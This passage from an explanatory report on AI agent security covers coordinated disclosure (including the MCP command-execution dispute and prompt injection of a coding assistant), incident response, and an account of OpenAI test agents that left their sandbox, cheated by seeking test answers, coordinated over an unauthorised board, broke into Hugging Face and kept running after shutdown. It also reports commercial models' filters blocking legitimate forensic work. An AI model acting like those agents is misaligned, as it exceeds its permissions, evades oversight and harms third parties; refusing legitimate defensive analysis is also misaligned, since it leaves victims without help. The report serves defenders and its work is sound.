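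*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine systems in safety-critical industries, treats who receives reports and what happens afterwards as separate design questions. The proposals for an AI ISAC mostly address who receives reports. For attacks by outsiders, existing ISACs could probably handle reports with a modest budget and some people who understand agents. For companies' own failures, the receiving body would have to offer companies something in return for reporting, as the FAA did for pilots. A new ISAC that didn't do this would have the same problem as SAFE.

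## Handling flaws that affect several companies' products

If an exchange finds that four firms' agents leaked files through the same document tool, someone still has to fix the tool. Its maker may not be able to do this alone, because the flaw might be in a free software library that fifty other products also contain. The volunteers who maintain the library may not know which products use it. As soon as one company publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, then try it on the other products.

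Under coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw privately tells the makers of the affected products first, so that a fix can be ready before the flaw becomes public. Everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret for an agreed period, called the embargo. Software companies have worked this way for decades, but AI agents make almost every step harder.

### From a private report to a public fix

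For example, a researcher might find that a malformed document can make the library run an attacker's code. The researcher privately sends the library's maintainers the affected version number and instructions for reproducing the flaw. The maintainers confirm the flaw, judge how serious it is and usually obtain a CVE number for it.

They then look for everyone else whose products have the flaw, which is often the slowest part. Some products contain the library under another name, or a copy that somebody modified years ago. Each company that joins has to learn enough about the flaw to test its own product, so it could also leak the details.

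The companies agree on a publication date. Before then, the maintainers write a fix, and the product makers build it into their own software and test it. On that date, they all release their updates, with an advisory listing the versions customers need to replace. Many customers take weeks to install the update.

An embargo without a deadline would give a slow maker no reason to hurry. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, normally gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw, or seven if attackers are already using it. Such deadlines are arbitrary, as makers often complain, but customers can't protect themselves from a flaw they don't know about, and an attacker may find it independently during the wait.

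### Who coordinates when there are many vendors

A finder can run the whole process alone when two or three vendors are involved. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, founded in 1988 after a self-spreading program disabled thousands of machines on the internet, can help with larger cases. It takes reports from finders who cannot reach a vendor or have too many to deal with. The centre contacts the vendors, gives them a shared online workspace for the case and publishes a note listing each vendor's status. It normally publishes 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists.

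The centre cannot order anyone to fix a flaw, so publication is its main source of pressure. For example, MS-Agent, an open-source framework for building agents, checked commands against a list of forbidden ones, but attackers could get around the list by disguising a command. Its developers provided neither a patch nor a statement during coordination. CERT published a note anyway, advising users to run the framework only on trusted input, isolate it and give it as few permissions as possible. The note also revealed the flaw to attackers, but it gave users steps they could take to reduce their risk.

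The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), founded in 1990, is an international association of teams that respond to security incidents for companies and governments. Someone who finds a flaw can use its directory to reach the right person abroad, but FIRST does not usually handle cases itself. It has written guidelines for disclosures that involve several parties, and it maintains the Traffic Light Protocol and the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10.

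All of this assumes that the maker agrees there is a flaw. In the best-known agent security dispute of 2026, the maker did not.

### The dispute over MCP's software kits

An MCP tool can run on a remote server or on the same machine as the agent. To start a local tool, the agent's software runs a command from its settings. Developers mostly add MCP to their products with official software development kits, which exist for ten programming languages. These kits pass the command to the operating system without checking that it starts an MCP tool, so anyone who can change the settings can run any program on the machine.

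This matters because people other than the machine's owner can sometimes change the settings. Researchers at OX Security, which sells software security products, found applications that let strangers do so, in some cases without a password. They also used a prompt injection to make a coding assistant, Windsurf, change its own settings without a click from the user. They ran commands on six live commercial services, and nine of the 11 directories they tried accepted a malicious test tool.

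OX Security claimed in *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* that the flaw affected software with more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 installations. The download figure is a poor measure of risk. *Ox Security Report*, a flyingpenguin blog post sympathetic to the researchers, gives 73 million downloads for the official Python kit and 79 million for two products that depend on it, which is presumably where the total comes from. Some installations would then count twice, and automated systems download the same software again each time they test a program. The 200,000 figure is an estimate, but the researchers did find 7,374 vulnerable servers on the public internet, which is still a lot of machines that strangers could take over.

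OX Security contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026. Anthropic replied that the behaviour was "expected", declined to change the protocol, and left developers to check what goes into the settings. In a longer answer, which flyingpenguin reproduces from the researchers' report, Anthropic wrote, "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". It did not object to publication, and OX Security published on 15 April, 98 days after contacting the company. According to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, Anthropic made no public statement, so almost everything known about its position comes from its critics.

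The Model Context Protocol project's security policy is the nearest thing to a public defence, though it doesn't mention the dispute. In it, the maintainers reason that a local tool can already do anything on the machine because somebody has chosen to run it. The project's software kit doesn't restrict the tool, so anyone who wants isolation has to add it. Two weeks before the researchers published, the maintainers' meeting notes equated the local connection with "arbitrary local binary execution", according to the security firm Cantina.

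Other companies gave similar answers. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists Amazon, NVIDIA, LangChain, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI among the vendors and projects that rejected its findings. Some said their products exist to let users run code. Others said developers are responsible for what they build with a development kit, or that the code runs in an isolated environment. The researchers accept the point about isolation but note that an attacker could still use the machine's computing power. Agreement among so many engineers is some evidence for the companies' position, but accepting the findings would also have meant more work for each company.

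### Who should have fixed it?

An application that lets a stranger choose which program runs on its server has a serious bug, whichever development kit it uses. ARMO, another security vendor, points out that many developer tools turn settings into commands, and suggests that the researchers picked MCP because of Anthropic's name. On this view, there were about a dozen separate bugs, and the researchers were right to report each one to the affected product's maintainers.

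But when so many teams make the same mistake with the same kit, the kit's design is probably part of the cause. Other researchers had already reported at least five flaws of this type, one product at a time. A change to the kits could protect products whose developers never read a security advisory.

Flowise, a tool for building agents, provides evidence for both sides. Its developers followed Anthropic's recommendation to filter commands and allowed only a few approved programs, but the researchers bypassed the filter by misusing one of them. This shows how hard it is for individual developers to check the settings safely. It also weakens the researchers' proposal to put a list of permitted commands in the official kits, because attackers might bypass that list in the same way. VentureBeat describes Anthropic's best technical argument similarly, saying that filtering would either break the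 local connection or move the attack one layer down.

The researchers made three other proposals. The first was that kits start only tools described in a fixed manifest, so that nobody could enter an arbitrary command. This would protect users much better than a filter, but it would make more work for developers who write their own small tools. The second was that developers switch on a clearly marked dangerous mode before using commands that can change. However, a kit could not easily detect where a command came from, and developers who needed the mode too often would turn it on everywhere. The third was that directories list only tools with a signed manifest from a verified developer, which would be worth doing whether or not the kits change. Anthropic declined all four proposals, but it revised a security document to advise caution with local connections.

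It was also unclear who had the authority to decide. The Agentic AI Foundation looks after MCP, but Tom's Hardware noted that Anthropic was still responsible for the reference kits. Someone who found a flaw and disagreed with Anthropic's engineers had no obvious body to appeal to, since CoSAI can only give advice on MCP.

Because there was no central fix to wait for, the researchers made more than 30 separate disclosures. At publication, three of the ten products in their table of CVE numbers had patches, one had added a warning, and the flaws in the other six had only been reported. Some may have been fixed since. One change to the kits could have replaced much of this work, but it would also have placed new restrictions on thousands of developers who had done nothing wrong.

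The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project now has clearer procedures, although it hasn't said whether they are a response to the dispute. When someone reports a flaw in one official kit, its maintainers check with those of the other kits so they can release fixes together. The project says a Security Interest Group helps reporters who can't find the right maintainer. The group meets monthly and is open to anyone, so it can direct a private report to the right place but shouldn't discuss the details.

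Changes to the protocol itself take longer. In November the Model Context Protocol maintainers moved to two releases a year, with the next due on 30 March 2027. New features must be final about two and a half months before a release, so a redesign proposed in December would probably have to wait until September. The maintainers can add critical security fixes well after that deadline, but they would first have to agree that the problem is critical.

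### When the flaw is in an agent's behaviour

Flaws in an agent's behaviour are hard to confirm because an agent, unlike the code in the MCP dispute, does not behave the same way every time. If a prompt injection works in 2 per cent of attempts, a developer who tries it 20 times has a 67 per cent chance of seeing nothing and may close the report. It takes about 150 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it work at least once. A useful report therefore needs the number of attempts and successes, the exact model version and the agent's settings, as well as the text of the attack.

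CVSS scores do not fit these flaws well either. A score reflects how an attacker reaches a product, what access and user action the attack requires, and how much damage it does. For an injection, the damage depends mainly on what the customer has let the agent do. A hidden paragraph that does little harm when an agent can only write summaries could expose everyone's pay when the agent can read the salary file and send mail. Customers can adjust a CVSS score to their own circumstances, but most people see only the published number. CVSS also has no direct way to record how often an attack works, such as one time in fifty.

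People can disagree about whether a flaw counts as a vulnerability if the user has to approve the action. According to OX Security, most coding assistants ask for at least one approval before they change their MCP settings, so their makers don't count the problem as a vulnerability. But the user may not know what the change does. Windsurf was the only assistant to receive a CVE number, because it did not ask for approval.

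Different models can also share a weakness. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues searched for strings of text that broke the safeguards of small open models, and found that many also worked on commercial chatbots whose inner workings they could not see. Someone who finds such a flaw has to guess which other models share it. Testing them all may break some companies' terms of use, and telling every developer without testing would produce false alarms. Some downloaded copies of open-weight models will also stay vulnerable after the flaw is made public.

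It is also unclear when an embargo on a behavioural flaw should end. The usual rule is to publish once a fix exists, but extra training might only cut an injection's success rate from 40 per cent to 3 per cent. An attacker who can send a thousand messages would still expect 30 to succeed. It seems better for companies to agree in advance on a publication date and a target success rate, and to publish the type of attack and the controls that limit its damage, but not the text of a working attack.

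### FLARE-AI: one form for many recipients

To follow the procedure, a finder must first work out where to send the report. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 ways to report AI flaws, run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. OpenAI's security form had seven fields, while the form from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, had 53. Only three of the 12 allowed anonymous reports. Most asked for the model's name but not its version or how the person had accessed the model, details a developer needs to reproduce the flaw. The paper also found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly share the flaw.

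The proposed alternative is a common form called FLARE-AI. Its lead authors work at MIT, Northeastern, Harvard and Hugging Face, and their co-authors include staff of the CERT Coordination Center and Google. They consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and NVIDIA.

The form starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the last question is yes, the ordinary process stops and the reporter gets directions to the proper authorities, because possessing or sending the evidence may be a crime. The other two answers determine which questions follow. Six fields are compulsory, but a reporter can fill in up to 30.

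The software then turns the answers into a file that other programs can read. If the reporter names a model, the software suggests its developer and relevant coordinators and databases as recipients. The reporter chooses from dozens of recipients, and the software sends the report to those chosen by email or a direct connection. Reporters can also download the file and send it themselves. By default the software keeps no copy, so an attacker who broke into it would not find a store of unrepaired flaws.

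With FLARE-AI, a researcher could describe the document tool's hidden-text problem once and send the report to the tool's maker, three model developers and the CERT Coordination Center. This would save hours of form-filling and might reach a company the researcher would otherwise have left out. A coordinator would still have to get the five recipients to agree on who is responsible and when to publish. They would all learn of the flaw on the same day with no embargo in place, so the fastest could publish before the others had opened the report.

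There is little evidence so far that the reporting form works. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found, and the team fixed problems such as confusing terms and a missing "unknown" option. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to measure whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. They acknowledge that people could misuse the ability to send a report to many recipients at once, and that small developers may struggle to process machine-readable reports. Several organisations have promised to connect to the system, and their use of it will probably matter more than the form's design.

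### Spectre and Meltdown: seven months of secrecy

The Spectre and Meltdown flaws were the computer industry's hardest test of a large embargo. To save time, modern processors predict which instructions will come next and carry them out early. When a prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result but leaves traces in its fast memory, from which a malicious program can deduce passwords or other secrets. Meltdown mainly affected Intel's processors, while Spectre affected most modern ones, including those from AMD and Arm. Chip makers could not simply replace the hardware, so makers of operating systems, browsers and cloud services had to change their software.

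| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2017 | Google's Project Zero told Intel, AMD and Arm |
| June to December 2017 | The circle widened to large operating-system makers and cloud companies; other researchers found the flaws independently |
| November and December 2017 | Linux developers worked on a major change in public, without giving the full reason |
| Late December 2017 | An AMD engineer's public note on that change hinted at the cause |
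| 2 January 2018 | *The Register*, a technology news site, reported a serious flaw in Intel processors |
| 3 January 2018 | Google and the other researchers published the details |
| 9 January 2018 | The planned publication date |

The embargo ended six days early because outsiders could see the repair work. Linux developers discuss their code in public, and experienced readers wondered why the developers were rushing through a change that slowed computers down. MCP's software development kits are also open source, so a hurried fix could reveal a flaw in the same way. Code-hosting sites now let maintainers prepare fixes in private, but maintainers must eventually publish the code, and attackers will read it then.

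The people who knew kept the secret for seven months, which was impressive given how many of them there were, but many others who needed to know weren't told. Intel didn't tell the US government before the news broke, and later explained to Congress that it had seen no sign of attacks. Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker, knew before the government did. The CERT Coordination Center, which exists to handle such cases, found out from the public reports. It first advised replacing the processor, but soon changed its advice to installing updates. Smaller cloud companies could start work only after publication, and several set up a shared chat channel to exchange what they learned.

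Secrecy also hurt the quality of the fixes. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, complained that Intel had at first kept the main Linux companies from working together. In January some AMD computers failed to start after a Microsoft update, and Intel told customers to stop installing one of its own updates because it caused unexpected restarts. More testers might have caught these faults, but each would have raised the risk of a leak.

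### Microsoft's early warnings and two suspected leaks

Since 2008, Microsoft has given early warning of flaws to companies that make security products, such as antivirus software and network filters, through its Active Protections Program (MAPP). Shortly before Microsoft publishes its monthly updates, it sends members technical details of the flaws, sometimes with code that demonstrates an attack. Newer members get about a day's notice, and more trusted ones get longer. Members use the details to write rules that detect attacks, so that customers have some protection on the day of publication even if they haven't installed the update. In return, members sign a confidentiality agreement.

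In March 2012 Microsoft fixed a flaw in Windows Remote Desktop. Within days, code that exploited the flaw appeared on a Chinese website. Luigi Auriemma, who had discovered the flaw, recognised data from his confidential report in the code. In May Microsoft expelled Hangzhou DPTech Technologies from the Microsoft Active Protections Program, which gives security companies early details of flaws, for breaking its confidentiality agreement. The damage was limited because the fix was already out, but the code saved attackers much of the work of exploiting the flaw.

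The 2025 case was more serious and is less certain. On 7 July, attackers began to exploit flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation. Microsoft released its first updates a day later, but they were incomplete. Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro, which belongs to the programme, said that members had received notices on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. The attackers broke into more than 400 organisations, and Microsoft linked some of the attackers to the Chinese state. Microsoft investigated whether details of the flaws had leaked through the programme. The timing is suspicious, but nobody has publicly proved a leak, and the attackers could have found the flaws on their own.

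In August 2025 Microsoft stopped sending demonstration code to security companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the government, including China, where a 2021 rule gives them 48 hours to do so. Those companies now get a written description when the updates come out. This is a sensible response to a specific legal risk, but it will delay protection for the companies' customers, including many firms with no connection to espionage.

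### How many people should know, and for how long?

Telling many defenders about a flaw shortly before it becomes public may be safer than telling a few of them months earlier, because the risk of a leak depends on how long companies must keep the secret as well as on how many know it. If each company had a 1 in 20,000 chance of leaking on any given day, ten companies that knew of a flaw for 216 days, the length of the Spectre embargo, would have about a 10 per cent chance of a leak. For a hundred security vendors with one day's notice, the chance would be about half a per cent. Real companies are not equally trustworthy, however, and one with a legal duty to tell a government may pose a greater risk in a day than another does in a year.

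When an agent has a flaw, a coordinator could first tell the people who can repair it, such as the maintainers of a software kit or the developer of a model. Once there is a fix to test, the coordinator could tell other vendors with the same weakness. Security companies and large deployers could be told a day or two before publication. The coordinator should include at least one representative of small companies from the start, since those told early about Spectre had little reason to think about them.

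Companies that deploy agents can often protect themselves without knowing how an attack works, which most owners of a flawed processor could not do. For example, they can switch off a document connector or require approval for outgoing mail until an update arrives. A coordinator could warn thousands of companies to take these steps without sending them the attack text. Attackers could still learn from the warning which connector to examine, and AI models that are good at finding flaws have probably shortened the time they need to find the flaw. The coordinator should therefore send the warning only when the fix is almost ready.

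## Responding together to an attack in progress

Defenders choose the timetable for coordinated disclosure, but during an attack the attacker sets the pace, and companies that may never have worked together have to find each other and act within hours. In 2009 a group of rivals worked together against the Conficker computer worm. In July 2026 OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, and nobody learned whose agents they were until a week after Hugging Face stopped them.

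### What has to exist beforehand

Suppose the poisoned price list goes out to a thousand firms on a Saturday night. The first firm to notice can stop its own agent, but only the maker of the document tool can strip hidden text for everyone, and only the mail provider behind the outside address can close that address. The firm needs a phone number for each that someone will answer that night. A security mailbox that staff don't read until Monday won't help. Contact lists also go out of date as people change jobs.

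The person who answers also needs the authority to act. An engineer who needs a vice-president's permission to switch off a connector may spend an hour trying to reach them. Companies can avoid this delay by writing down which systems the person on call may shut off without permission.

The group needs a lead, preferably from a company that is neither a victim nor a suspect. The lead cannot give orders to other firms, so they mostly keep track of who is doing what and bring each decision to the person who can make it.

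Members should agree in advance who may know what, because they will not have time to negotiate this during an attack. They also need a way to talk that does not depend on the victim's systems. At Hugging Face, the agents obtained working credentials for the company's internal messaging platform, according to OpenAI's technical report.

The quickest way to remove an intruder is often to erase and rebuild the affected machine, but this also destroys evidence of the attack. Where possible, responders should copy the logs and disks first. In July 2026, preserved files helped the two companies discover that they were investigating the same attack.

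### A worm with 250 new addresses a day

The Conficker worm began spreading in late November 2008 through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched about four weeks earlier. Many people had not installed the patch, and the worm eventually infected several million computers.

Earlier malware usually got its instructions from a few fixed web addresses, which defenders could shut down. The Conficker worm calculated 250 new addresses every day, and infected computers tried the list every three hours. To send them instructions, the worm's author, whom nobody has publicly identified, had to register only one of the addresses and put a file there. Encryption stopped anyone else who registered an address from taking over the computers.

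Researchers soon worked out the calculation, so they could list the addresses for any future date and register them first. But they would have had to register 250 a day, or about 7,500 a month. The security firm FireEye had recently tried the same tactic against Srizbi, another network of hijacked computers, but could afford it for only about two weeks, and the criminals regained control. To avoid the same outcome, Conficker's opponents needed help from the registries, the organisations that keep the master lists for address endings such as .com.

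The fullest history of the effort is The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), which the US Department of Homeland Security commissioned. In late January 2009 the Shadowserver Foundation, a security group, set up a mailing list. Around the same time, T.J. Campana of Microsoft contacted Rodney Joffe of Neustar, the registry for .biz. Joffe asked ICANN, which coordinates the internet's address system, to waive its registration fees. ICANN agreed, although it had never received such a request.

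A few days later, registries, researchers, ICANN and an FBI agent met in Atlanta during a conference on threats to the address system. Only three companies ran the five domain endings that the first version of the worm used. A second version had added three more, including China's .cn. Some members had worried that China would not cooperate, but its authorities agreed soon after a local holiday.

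Microsoft announced the Conficker Working Group on 12 February and offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest of the worm's author. By then the group had registered every address the worm would try for the next ten days. Its members came to include competing antivirus companies such as Symantec, McAfee and Kaspersky. Infected machines now contacted the defenders' servers, which recorded where the connections came from. The group stored this data at Georgia Tech, a university that competed with none of the companies, under agreements about who could use it.

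### From 250 addresses to 50,000

The worm's author was evidently following the defenders' work. A version that researchers found in late February was due to start generating 50,000 addresses a day on 1 April, across more than 100 country-code domains. The group had less than three weeks to organise the registries in those countries.

ICANN had never before tried to reach all of these registries in an emergency and used whatever contacts it had. The group sent each registry a standard briefing that explained the threat and what to do. The vast majority cooperated, though some replied that they would need a court order to block an address that somebody already owned, and one accused ICANN of threatening it.

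Meanwhile the group made mistakes with the old list. On two days in March it failed to block two or three addresses (The Rendon Group's history gives both figures). The malware's author used the gaps to move more machines to the new version, which reached nearly a million. Human error was the main cause. Most of the defenders were volunteers, many with full-time jobs elsewhere, and they had to block every address because the author needed only one.

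The new version was harder to block, but missing a single address did less harm. Each machine tried only 500 of the 50,000 addresses, so about 1 per cent of the machines would contact any one unblocked address in a day. With the old list, every infected machine that was switched on could contact an unblocked address. This may be partly why many members still thought the old versions mattered more.

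By late March the group's mailing list had grown to at least 300 people, and some members feared that the worm's author was one of them. By then the group had split into subgroups for tasks such as analysing the worm, registering addresses and dealing with the press, and about a dozen people made the main decisions. Members later wished they had organised this way earlier, although the subgroups did not always tell each other what they were doing.

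On 1 April, after weeks of alarming press coverage, the group blocked all the addresses and nothing happened. A week later the author got around the block. The new version let infected machines pass files directly to each other, and the author used this to install spam software and a fake antivirus program.

### What the group could and could not do

Nearly all the members interviewed for the history said they had kept the author from controlling the infected machines. This seems right for the older versions, which were on most of those machines, since the author doesn't appear to have updated them again after March. It is less true of the newest version, as the fake antivirus program showed.

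The history draws on interviews with 15 of the group's members, who also reviewed the draft, so it is partly a self-assessment. Nobody knows how much damage the group prevented. The attacker does not seem to have tried very hard, and may have been scared off by the publicity or never have planned a large attack.

Members judged the effort to clean infected computers much more harshly, and one called it an "absolute failure". A year after the worm appeared, between 5 million and 13 million computers still carried its older versions. The group could see where infected machines were connecting from, but their owners or internet providers had to clean them. Many owners never updated Windows, some because their copies were counterfeit. Nobody was paying for a general clean-up, and Joffe complained that laws against running software on other people's computers also stopped defenders from releasing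 a cure. The group formed a subgroup for cleaning only after the April deadline.

Hijacked agents could pose a similar problem. A mail provider can close the address that receives stolen files, but this does not remove false entries an attacker has planted in agents' memories. Each company would have to find and delete those entries itself.

Relations with the US government were poor. Officials joined the mailing lists and collected information, but members said they got little back. One described the government's role as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge". Members' research also appeared word for word in classified briefings, without credit. This was rude and could also mislead officials, who might read the same finding in two reports and think two teams had confirmed it.

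The US government did fund SRI International, a research institute that quickly analysed the Conficker worm. Members disagreed about how much more government involvement they wanted. Some thought working with registries abroad would have been harder if the government had led. Everyone who raised the subject wanted stronger law enforcement, and some suggested that police action might be the only way to end a threat like Conficker permanently.

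The effort to contain Conficker lasted much longer than its members had expected. ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review* (2010) describes a containment period of nearly a year, and several volunteers spoke of burnout. One thought the Zeus malware had grown so large partly because everybody was busy with Conficker.

### Who knew what about the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off. Agents in the test reached the internet and then broke into Hugging Face. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the test's answers. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working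 separately used an unauthorised message board.

Most of the dates in the table come from OpenAI's technical report. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* gives Hugging Face's dates for the break-in, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports the activity in May.

| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 13 May | Agents used two Hugging Face users' accounts and apparently probed the site | Apparently nobody, until an outside researcher found the traces in September |
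| Saturday 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged agents' activity during a test | OpenAI's on-call staff, who advised that the test need not stop |
| Sunday 5 July | Staff found that an internal service had been compromised and took it offline; tests resumed two days later | OpenAI, which reported a flaw to the service's maker |
| Saturday 11 July | Agents entered Hugging Face's production systems | Apparently nobody at OpenAI |
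| Monday 13 July | Hugging Face cut off their access | Hugging Face, which did not know whose agents they were |
| Thursday 16 July | Hugging Face published an account and said it had told the police | The public |
| Friday 17 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected | Both companies, without seeing the connection |
| Sunday 19 July | A new alert led OpenAI to stop the tests | OpenAI, still without seeing the connection |
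| Monday 20 July | The companies compared evidence | Both companies |
| Tuesday 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | Everyone |

OpenAI's alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came at weekends, and the agents entered Hugging Face on a Saturday. Hugging Face has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

The conversation between OpenAI and Hugging Face on 17 July was a missed opportunity. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates it to 16 July. Hugging Face had just announced that autonomous agents had attacked it. Twelve days before the conversation, OpenAI had found signs of agents at work in one of its own compromised systems. But OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a possible fellow victim, and its staff apparently did not consider that the agents might be theirs.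 The people who made contact may not have known about the earlier compromise. Even the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood at the time that agents were communicating with each other.

After the next alert, OpenAI took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. The following day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials in files they had preserved from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them, and had seen both the storage account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

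Turning the agents off completely took longer still. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models, but on 29 July it found another version running.

By then, Hugging Face had reported the breach as a crime, which turned out to have come from an OpenAI experiment. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw the complaint. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

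Outside checks on this history are limited. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). That period leaves out the decision of 27 June and the whole response after 13 July, and the main evidence for both is OpenAI's own account. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

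### Why commercial models refused to help

Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruders. An analyst spending a minute on each would have needed about seven working weeks to read it. The company's staff used AI models to reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, which it does not name. This required sending the models large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines and did in hours what would usually have taken days.

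Running the model in-house also meant that no stolen credentials left the company. If Hugging Face had sent its evidence to OpenAI's models, it would have unknowingly given that evidence to the company whose agents had broken in. OpenAI meant no harm, but a victim may not want a possible suspect to hold the evidence.

Hugging Face advised defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and to have it ready before an attack. It did not argue that providers should remove their safety filters. On 21 July, eight days after Hugging Face cut off the agents, OpenAI (2026) said it had added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for defenders.

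A small firm may not have the hardware to run a large model. A joint group could keep one ready for its members on a neutral host, much as Georgia Tech held the Conficker data. Members would have to trust the host with their logs, and they should agree the terms beforehand.

### What preparation would have changed

The people fighting the Conficker worm met in Atlanta about ten weeks after it appeared. They had that long because the worm mostly spread and waited. The agents in Hugging Face's systems went from running commands on one server to controlling parts of several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. A group of companies cannot write its rules that quickly, so it has to rely on what it has already agreed.

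The two attacks also differed in who could stop them. Blocking Conficker required registries in more than a hundred countries to act, but once they had the list, each knew what to block. OpenAI alone could have switched off its agents, but it did not know that they were inside Hugging Face, and Hugging Face did not know whom to ask. If a criminal uses a developer's hosted model, the developer can suspend the account once a victim provides enough detail to identify it. If the criminal runs a downloaded model, no developer can switch it off, so defenders have to block addresses and accounts one by one, as they did in 2009.

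A list of emergency contacts at the registries would have saved the group fighting Conficker much of March. ICANN has since worked on getting a security contact for each registry. Members also thought two or three paid staff might have caught the addresses the group missed, though some doubted it. Preparation alone seems less likely to have cleaned millions of computers belonging to strangers.

Preparation would mainly have shortened the week in which Hugging Face did not know who was behind the attack. On 13 July the company could have sent the major model developers a short list of the server names and outside accounts in its logs and asked whether they recognised any. The name of OpenAI's server was in that evidence, though Hugging Face may not have found it by then. SAFE's proposed deadlines would be too long for this kind of request. Hugging Face and OpenAI also had no obvious shared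 channel, since Hugging Face was not in the Frontier Model Forum and NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance only later that month.

A quick answer would have come too late to protect Hugging Face, but it could have led OpenAI to stop its agents up to six days earlier, before they broke further into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The owners of four accounts on other services could also have learned sooner that the agents had used their accounts.

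To prevent the break-in, OpenAI would have had to act on the warnings of May, June or early July, when no outsider knew there was anything to ask about. OpenAI says the monitoring it uses now would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company made the estimate after it knew what to look for. A joint group cannot do this monitoring, but it can ask members whether their on-call staff are allowed to stop a test.

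### A drill for the first hour

A task force can find many of these weaknesses in an exercise lasting an hour or two. The version below, based on the two cases, starts at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, when a company that runs a document service notices unknown agents copying its customers' files. Its logs contain the name of an unfamiliar server. The participants do not know that the server belongs to a model developer in the group.

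Five roles are enough:

- The lead comes from an uninvolved company and keeps track of decisions and who has to make them.
- The victim's responder may disconnect the document service.
- Each model developer's responder may pause tests and suspend customers' accounts.
- The record keeper notes the time of every decision and checks that somebody has copied the logs.
- The controller wrote the scenario, releases new facts on a schedule, and plays the police, customers and journalists.

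CoSAI's incident response framework can help each company with its internal steps, so the drill should concentrate on what passes between companies.

| Minutes | Decision | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | Whom does the victim call? | The number belongs to someone who has left, or the only contact is a mailbox |
| 10 to 15 | Where will the group talk, and who may join? | People carry on in the victim's own chat system |
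| 15 to 25 | Does the victim disconnect the service now? | Staff erase machines before copying the logs, or wait until they understand everything |
| 15 to 45 | Is any of this activity ours? | A developer checks whether it is a victim but not whether it is the source |
| 45 to 60 | Whom else do we warn, and what do we say publicly? | Two companies prepare conflicting statements, or nobody calls the other possible victims |

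The developers get 30 minutes because OpenAI has adopted a similar rule. Its teams are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes of an alert that it is a false alarm. In the drill, a developer that is still unsure at minute 45 should also pause the activity.

Meanwhile, the victim's team should try to summarise a sample log of realistic attack commands, using whichever model they would use in an emergency. If the model refuses and they have no other, the group finds this out before a real attack. The controller can also announce halfway through that the first public statement was wrong. This is realistic, because Hugging Face first mentioned some internal datasets and credentials, and OpenAI later reported that the agents had also downloaded four private code repositories.

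The group should repeat the drill without warning, and at least once with an attacker whose agents run on a downloaded model. In that case no developer can answer the victim's question, so the members have to find out which hosting and network companies could block the agents and whether anyone has their phone numbers.

A drill is less useful for testing whether people will act when they have something to lose. Outside a drill, pausing a test might waste weeks of computing time, and an admission might end up in court. Companies can reduce the first fear by promising in writing not to punish anyone on call for stopping a test that turns out to be harmless.

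## Producing shared guidance, tests and tools

Between emergencies, joint groups mostly write guidance, tests and software that other companies can use. Each piece takes skilled people months, and several groups compete for the same few people. A group can easily spend a year on something that one company could have done alone.

### Choosing what to make

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) tried to rank possible AI security projects. Researchers from the security firm Irregular and the think tank RAND invited 30 experts to early interviews and held five interviews, which helped them list 60 projects. At a workshop, 14 people from industry, government and civil society added ideas and scored each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated how much work each project would take, and two researchers counted existing efforts in each area.

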